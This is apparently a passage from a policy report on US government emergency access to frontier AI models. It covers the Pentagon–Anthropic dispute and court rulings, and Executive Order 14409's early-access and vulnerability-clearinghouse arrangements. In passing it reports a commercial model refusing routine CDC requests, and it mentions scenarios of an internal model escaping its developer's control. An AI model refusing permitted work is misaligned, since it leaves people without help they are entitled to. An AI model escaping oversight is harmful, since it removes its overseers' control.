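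Shortages make any reserve more expensive. CNAS finds that chip manufacturing is becoming a binding limit on how fast companies can add computing power. Leading AI chips compete for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If scarcity doubled the rental price in the example to $8, the standby payments would double too, raising the reserve's annual cost from $256 million to $462 million. The airline reserve has a similar weakness. Aviation Week's *USAF* reported in November 2026 that the Air Force's mobility chief feared a shortage of new wide-body aircraft could make the fleet less reliable. Buying chips for a stockpile would make the shortage slightly worse, whereas a reserve of working chips only changes who uses them in an emergency. Companies could also pledge a percentage of their chips instead of a fixed number, so that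 the reserve grew and modernised along with their data centres.

The comparison with airlines is weakest on permission. An airline controls everything needed to fly the aircraft it pledges, but a cloud company often does not own the model running on its chips. Google could pledge both its chips and its own Gemini models. Amazon could pledge chips but would need Anthropic's agreement before promising the government access to Claude. A computing reserve would therefore need contracts with developers as well as cloud companies, and the developers' contracts should cover new models as they come out.

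Developers would probably want something like the airlines' right of refusal. An airline uses that right to protect its crew and aircraft, and the military can respond by changing the route or waiting for the danger to pass. A developer might refuse because it objects to what the government wants to do with the model, and practical changes like these would not resolve that objection. The two sides could reduce the risk of such a refusal by agreeing beforehand on which tasks the model may be used for. The list would be fairly easy to write for a cyberattack on hospitals, since it would consist mostly of reading logs, finding flaws and testing repairs, but a list for a war would have to deal with surveillance and weapons.

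## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on whether the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon then barred Anthropic from its contracts, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

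The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and most of the facts in it are uncontested. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

### Claude in military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms in March 2025. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

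By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce those two rules by technical means. Once the department or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a new model and have the department and its cloud providers test and approve it.

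In 2025 the commercial version of Claude also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during routine use, a problem that could have mattered in an emergency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix it.

### The "any lawful use" policy

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services.

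Under Hegseth's terms, the company cannot set its own limits. The law is the only limit, and the government's lawyers interpret it first. This matters most where the law permits something the company considers dangerous. For example, agencies can already buy some commercial records about Americans, and an AI model could use them to reconstruct the movements of millions of people.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be grave.

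The two sides also disagreed about how exceptions would be granted. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's practical objection was reasonable, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a supplier.

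Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

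Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. No court has ruled on that use of the Act.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

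At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Defense Department and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

Hegseth's own post, a little over an hour later, directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The ban would have covered a cloud company selling servers to Anthropic for purely civilian work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

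The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. One of the laws behind the designation, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The department's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's post. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a position Michael did not hold.

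On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the ban did to civilian agencies

A dispute over weapons and surveillance led several agencies that would respond to the hypothetical weekend attack on hospitals and utilities to lose access to Claude. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. The Department of Health and Human Services moved to disable its Claude service, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, suspended access. The General Services Administration removed Claude from a shared AI service for federal agencies on the day of Trump's order.

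On 26 March Lin blocked the ban while the case continued. If the weekend attack had come during the 27 days between the president's order and Lin's ruling, responders who had learned to use Claude would have had to do without it or get permission to ignore the order. The government had taken 18 months to clear Anthropic for classified work, but its agencies began shutting off access within hours of the order.

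A government that loses one AI supplier can still use others. An agency with accounts at two developers could have switched, although its staff would also have needed to know the second model's weaknesses. For emergency planning, this is a good reason to keep at least two suppliers in routine use.

### The two positions

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and military commanders are responsible for operations, while Congress and the courts set the legal limits. If a supplier can add its own limits, its executives get a say in which lawful missions go ahead, and they might raise new objections after the armed forces have come to depend on the product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, defends this position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created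 when a crucial AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic argued that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The company also knows more than its customer about where the model fails, so some of its restrictions were closer to a manufacturer's warning than a political demand.

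Despite the public insults, each side accepts part of the other's case. Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", and Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon may buy from somebody else. The harder question is whether the government may also punish a supplier that refuses.

The argument that Anthropic would withdraw Claude during a crisis was weak for copies already installed. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that Anthropic's access to installed models was "not DoW's true concern".

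Anthropic could still decline to supply a newer model, leaving the department with a copy that would soon be out of date. The danger would also be greater with a hosted service. The Pentagon was therefore right to want a promise of continued service, though it misdescribed the technical risk.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had used two laws. It sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban. It challenged a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

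| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under challenge | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, section 3252 designation | Designation under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked all three | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal of the March ruling, paused to await the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October |

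In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Much of the evidence for retaliation came from the government's own statements. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo linked the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and granted Anthropic clearances.

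Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition, which concerns covert sabotage, because the company had argued openly about its contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The company also lost one claim, that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to order agencies to stop using its products.

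The D.C. Circuit saw the dispute very differently. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

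Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Henderson dissented. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

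The wording of the two laws explains part of the split. Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" may do, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. A stubborn domestic supplier fits the second definition more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had different threats in mind, as its own words show.

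The majority had a point about opacity, because testers cannot prove that a model has no hidden tendencies. But this is true of every developer's model, including those the Pentagon kept buying. Unlike the other developers, Anthropic stated its limits openly and refused to drop them. That may show that the company is willing to resist the department, but it is weak evidence that it would secretly tamper with a model. Lin's reading of the facts is more convincing, though the Pentagon could still win if the 2018 Act gives the Secretary enough discretion.

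Outside parties filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Those who filed for Anthropic included retired senior officers and Alan Rozenshtein, so his analysis of the Defense Production Act comes from someone who took a side in the dispute.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, warned of more uncertainty for contractors. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s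 Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### Business during the ban

From April, Anthropic was excluded from Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. The government soon wanted more from the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, for defensive security work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House.

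News reports from around that time, which Anthropic submitted to the California court, indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was apparently adopting the model while Defense Department leaders defended the ban.

Officials continued to send mixed signals. Michael posted in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company's status, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

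On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The D.C. Circuit's ruling later that month let the Pentagon continue removing Claude, so the removal was apparently still incomplete.

Anthropic told the California court that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave the point little weight because the growth came after the March injunction.

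### What rival companies accepted

The Pentagon's other suppliers accepted its main demand, although their terms differ in detail.

- **xAI**, Elon Musk's company, agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum.
- **OpenAI** announced a classified agreement within hours of the ban. It accepted all lawful purposes, but its published terms also bar the department from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. A few days later it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software.
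- **Google** signed a classified agreement in April that reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's two restrictions, but the limit on weapons refers to existing law and policy. If the department changed its policy on human control, the restriction could weaken too. Anthropic wanted limits that would not change with policy. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's hosting of the models is a more practical protection because it gives the company a technical control that Anthropic lacked on Claude Gov.

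In May, the Pentagon approved eight companies for its classified networks, including all three of these companies (xAI was by then part of Musk's SpaceX) but not Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore had alternatives, which supports Hegseth's view that it did not need to accept Anthropic's terms but also makes it harder to argue that it needed to compel Anthropic.

### Congress

Congress has left the dispute mostly to the courts. When the Secretary uses section 3252, the law requires him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures. Lin counted this as a violation of the law, but the committees apparently did not ask for more information.

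Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March that would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and for killing without human authorisation. A law like this could settle much of the dispute. Anthropic's two restrictions would become largely unnecessary, because "any lawful use" would no longer include the uses the company feared. Elected officials would also have set the limits, as the Pentagon says they should.

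### A risk and a necessity

Hegseth threatened both a supply chain designation, which removes a product from military systems, and an order under the Defense Production Act, which would keep it there. Lin treated the second threat as evidence that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

The two labels can sometimes both be true. A hospital with only one oxygen supplier depends on that company and has good reason to worry about it. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would refuse a mission, the more it needed Claude, the more harm a refusal would do.

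Forcing Anthropic to supply more software makes much less sense if the department suspected the company of planting hidden faults in it. The department could reply that replacing software takes time, and that using a tested copy for six more months is safer than installing a new one. That reply is consistent with its later argument about updates, but not with Michael's original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, or with the attempt to sign a new contract the day after the designation.

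The Pentagon already had the ordinary remedy of ending the contract and using another supplier, so its real complaint seems to have been about Anthropic's refusal.

### What two years of routine use did not settle

Routine use gave the Pentagon installed models, security approvals and staff who knew how to use Claude, but it did not settle what would happen when the department wanted something outside the usage policy. The contract limited two uses, but the Pentagon and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for urgent exceptions. They negotiated over one only once the whole relationship was in doubt.

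The Pentagon and Anthropic could have written down some exceptions beforehand. For instance, a contract might allow an AI system to fire at incoming missiles without human approval once a named commander has declared an attack and the system has passed agreed tests. The commander would not need to call anyone, and the company could review the records a week later. This would not have resolved the disagreement over mass surveillance, because Anthropic objected to the use itself.

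A contract also needs terms that apply if the relationship breaks down. The company could promise to keep an installed model available for six months after either side ends the agreement, and to finish supporting any emergency already under way. The government could promise that a dispute with one department would not cut off the others. CISA and the hospitals it helps would then keep their access while the Pentagon and the developer argued about weapons. A president determined to punish the company might break that promise too.

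## Early government access to new models under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites AI developers to give the government their most capable new models before other outside users get them. The order covers the weeks before a model's release, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic had argued over models already in service. Officials who had used the newest model before its release would already know what it can do when an emergency began, but the order does not entitle them to keep using it.

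Parts of this arrangement predate the order. A small federal office had been testing new models by agreement since 2024, and in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected defenders their strongest cybersecurity models.

### Testing by agreement

The office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Under the agreements, NIST would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service says the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

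In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its older agreements to suit the new administration. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Testers cannot learn whether a model can break into a power company if it refuses to try. Responders to the imagined weekend attack would want similar versions. Some of the tests can run on classified systems, and experts from several agencies take part, so a few officials should already know how such versions behave.

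However, the agreements cover evaluation and research. NIST's announcement does not mention a right to use a model provided for testing to respond to a real attack, and helping several hundred victims at once takes far more computing than testing a model. CAISI would need new permission from the developer and many more chips before its testers could help victims.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to defenders but not to the public, because it judged the model too good at hacking. It distributed the first version, Mythos Preview, through its programme Project Glasswing. Besides the launch partners, Anthropic admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

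Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the roughly 50 partners soon found more than ten thousand serious flaws, or about 200 each. People could not verify and patch the flaws as fast as the model found them. Early access of this kind helps most before an emergency, because attackers cannot use a flaw that a hospital's software supplier has already fixed.

On the day President Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of them maintain software that other organisations rely on. Choosing such partners makes sense for prevention, since one manufacturer can repair a pump controller for every utility that uses it. It does less to help a small utility under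 attack, which would probably have no account.

OpenAI offered different levels of access to more defenders. In April it demonstrated a cyber model to about 50 federal practitioners. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. At that point OpenAI was deciding which government defenders could use its model. When the company launched its Daybreak programme in May, CyberScoop reported that it had said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

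By August, security firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture could use OpenAI's cyber models in work for their own customers, including incident response. The Daybreak Blue access level supports general defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for more closely supervised tasks such as simulated break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access does not pass from the security firm to its customers.

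This would save time in the weekend attack, because a hospital could get help from a firm it already employs without applying to OpenAI. But the firms would need enough staff to respond, and incident responders were already turning victims away in October. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to Daybreak in September, mainly for frontline defenders with few resources, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*.

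### The text of the order

The order gives the government a part in choices that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making themselves. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following sequence:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
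3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order contains no step for public release, though news reports often describe the 30 days as a preview before the public gets the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says such reports are either mistaken or use "public" in an unusual sense.

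Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. The government could have it from 1 September, thirty days before the partners and three months before the public. If the developer and the government never agreed on a public release, the model might stay with the partners indefinitely. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

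The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It also allows for requirements on how officials use the model and leaves the details to the framework, so a developer could try to limit agencies to testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study these terms carefully before joining, because the government would be handling an unreleased product that competitors would want to see. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a collection of sensitive model details on federal systems would attract attackers.

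Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority but does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because an official had ignored the word "voluntary".

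### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse within 30 days for software flaws that AI models find. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and distribute patches. Without that coordination, several teams might scan the same hospital software and send its maker the same report, while nobody checked other software.

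The administration announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating within the Treasury. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun to receive reports of flaws from several industries and rank the flaws by priority.

In the weekend attack, Gold Eagle could identify the flaw the attackers were using, get the vendor working on a patch, and send the tested patch to every affected utility. It comes closer to a working emergency service than anything else the order created. But it depends on companies being willing to report flaws in their own products, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* noted in August.

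Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing information. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might later order its release. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies from some lawsuits, but only for information that falls within its terms. The launch announcement also left unclear how companies would join and what rules would govern the information, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

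Funding is another weakness. Gold Eagle uses existing resources, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for a clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. A service that has to expand within hours needs spare staff, and existing budgets rarely cover them.

### From a request to a threat

The administration began restricting models before the voluntary framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Froman explains in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The controls still allowed American citizens to use the models, but Anthropic took both offline for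 everyone.

*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. The models were unavailable for 18 days, six times as long as the imagined attack. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs options between those extremes. For example, the government could stop new sign-ups while leaving the model available to hospitals' security teams.

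On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 partners the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

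Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. But OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

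Later that month, CNBC's sources said the White House was dictating who could receive new models from both companies. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense if a company can stay out of the programme but must accept the government's choices once it joins.

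The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that the framework included an exemption for lower-cost open models.

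In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

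A few days later, Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael was the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and he now also sat on the president's AI task force. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

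Michael was talking about cooperation in general, not the 30-day access. Still, any developer thinking of declining that access would have to take the threat into account. The June controls had shown that the government could make a model unavailable worldwide, including to paying customers in the United States.

### What officials would have in an emergency

Suppose the weekend attack begins ten days after a developer gives the government a new model. Analysts at the NSA and CISA already have accounts and know which tasks the model does badly, so they could start using it to read logs within minutes. No other arrangement examined so far would give officials a model this new that they already knew how to use.

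They would run into trouble when they tried to do more. The access terms might allow only testing, or forbid analysts from showing the model's output to a water company that has not signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer would very probably waive such limits, but on a Saturday night somebody would first have to reach a person there who can approve the waiver.

Getting enough computing power would be the larger problem. The example needs 6,400 chips, and the order does not reserve any. A developer close to a launch may have set chips aside for expected customers and could lend them to responders, but it has not committed to doing so. The order also does not specify who would pay.

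If the attack came after the 30 days, the officials might have no access. Just Security notes that the order has no provision for the government's access after the period ends. The trusted partners could be using the new model while CISA waited for permission to log in again. Developers and agencies could avoid this with a short clause that keeps the government's accounts open until public release and then converts them to ordinary service.

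| Arrangement | Who chooses the users | What it would add in an emergency | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developers and CAISI | Officials who have tested models with fewer safeguards | Permission to use the models in a real attack |
| Glasswing | Anthropic, reportedly with government approval since July | Software with fewer unpatched flaws | Accounts for most victims |
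| Daybreak | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval since July | Help through security firms that victims already employ | Enough human responders |
| The order's 30-day access | Developers and the government | Familiarity with the newest model | Reserved computing and continuing service |
| Gold Eagle | Not publicly explained | One place to report flaws and distribute patches | Dedicated funding and clear rules for joining |

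The order does not name anyone who could declare an emergency and change the terms of access. Under the definition used for the other cases, it therefore provides early access but no means of activation.

The order's most useful provision for hospitals, in a different section, tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". If CISA had arranged this before the attack, many victims could start work without waiting for federal analysts. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

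Approving users one at a time would slow this down. Assuming an official needs 30 minutes to check each organisation, checking 500 affected organisations would take 250 hours of work. Five officials working around the clock would need 50 of the 72 hours available, and contested cases could take much longer than 30 minutes each. The government could instead approve whole categories in advance, such as every hospital that uses an approved security firm.

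### Models that never reach a partner

Some of the most capable models may never enter the 30-day process, because the period counts back from the date the developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. A model that the developer keeps for its own researchers has no such date.

Developers could still show the government an internal model, because the order lets them request an assessment of any model under development. CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, but NIST does not say whether the developers intended to release them later. A company has much less reason to submit a model that it will never sell, since an assessment takes staff time and might lead officials to ask for restrictions. It might still do so to get the government's help in protecting the model from theft.

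Internal models matter in two kinds of emergency. In a cyberattack, the best tool for finding the flaw the attackers exploited might be an internal model that no government analyst has ever used. In the scenarios Wasil and colleagues worry about, an internal model might be the danger, because it has escaped its developer's control or somebody has stolen its weights. Officials would then depend on the developer for even a basic description of what the model could do.

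Under the Defense Production Act, a company can refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use. Selling early access to trusted partners would weaken a developer's claim to this exception, which is another reason for caution. Giving government testers free access probably would not count as filling an order, but nobody has tested this.

As a modest remedy, developers could tell a few cleared officials whenever an internal model passes the cyber threshold and let them test it on the company's machines. The officials would learn what the model can do without creating another copy of the weights to guard. They would still need a separate agreement to use the model in a crisis.

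### Flexibility or licensing without law

Supporters of a voluntary system can argue that it is faster than legislation. Mythos Preview appeared in April, President Trump signed the order in June, and Congress would have struggled to pass a law in that time. Models change so often that a threshold written into a statute could soon cover every new model or none. The NSA can adjust a classified benchmark much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Companies that cooperate willingly may also hand over more than a law would require, including versions of their models without safeguards.

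A voluntary system can also help prepare for a mandatory one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is the "scaffolding" that workable mandatory rules would need, even though the order rules out using section 3 to impose such rules. If the tests identified dangerous models poorly, officials would learn this before Congress had made anyone's business depend on them.

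Critics reply that the administration already has a licensing system but avoids calling it one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the liberal Center for American Progress, makes this case in the most detail. It argues that the government sets secret standards, decides who gets a model early and tells the company when the model may go on sale. Congress has passed no law that explicitly gives the government this role. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" and said officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed.

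The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's statement about licensing. That is a fair description of the policy, but the controls do not contradict the order's text, because section 3(c) leaves the government's other powers unchanged. The order does not settle whether export-control laws allow officials to take a model away from the public.

"Licensing" also overstates how far the practice had gone by July. No law punished a developer simply for releasing a model without asking, and OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days. But Michael's threat in October made the charge of licensing much stronger. A company may have a legal right to decline, but it is not free to use it when an official has promised to retaliate with a power that took a rival's models offline.

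The secrecy creates opportunities for favouritism. The think tank gives the hypothetical example of one political party's national committee becoming a trusted partner before an election while the other's does not, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Large developers already have a more modest advantage, because they saw a draft of rules that smaller developers still cannot read. Just Security argues that leading companies may prefer such a system because helping to decide who gets access protects their position.

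Informal requests are also hard to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court over its supply chain designation because the Pentagon had issued a formal decision. OpenAI agreed to a request, which left no comparable decision for a judge to review. A formal licensing law would probably have given OpenAI written reasons and a right of appeal, so in this respect the voluntary system protects companies less than a mandatory one would.

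The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would also help in emergencies if it protected vetted defenders' access during a restriction. Hospitals could then include a restricted model in their emergency plans without worrying that a dispute between its developer and the White House would cut them off.

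Only the benchmark and thresholds are classified, so the White House could publish the rest of the framework, including how a defender becomes a trusted partner, without waiting for Congress. A water utility could then learn the rules and prepare its application before an attack.

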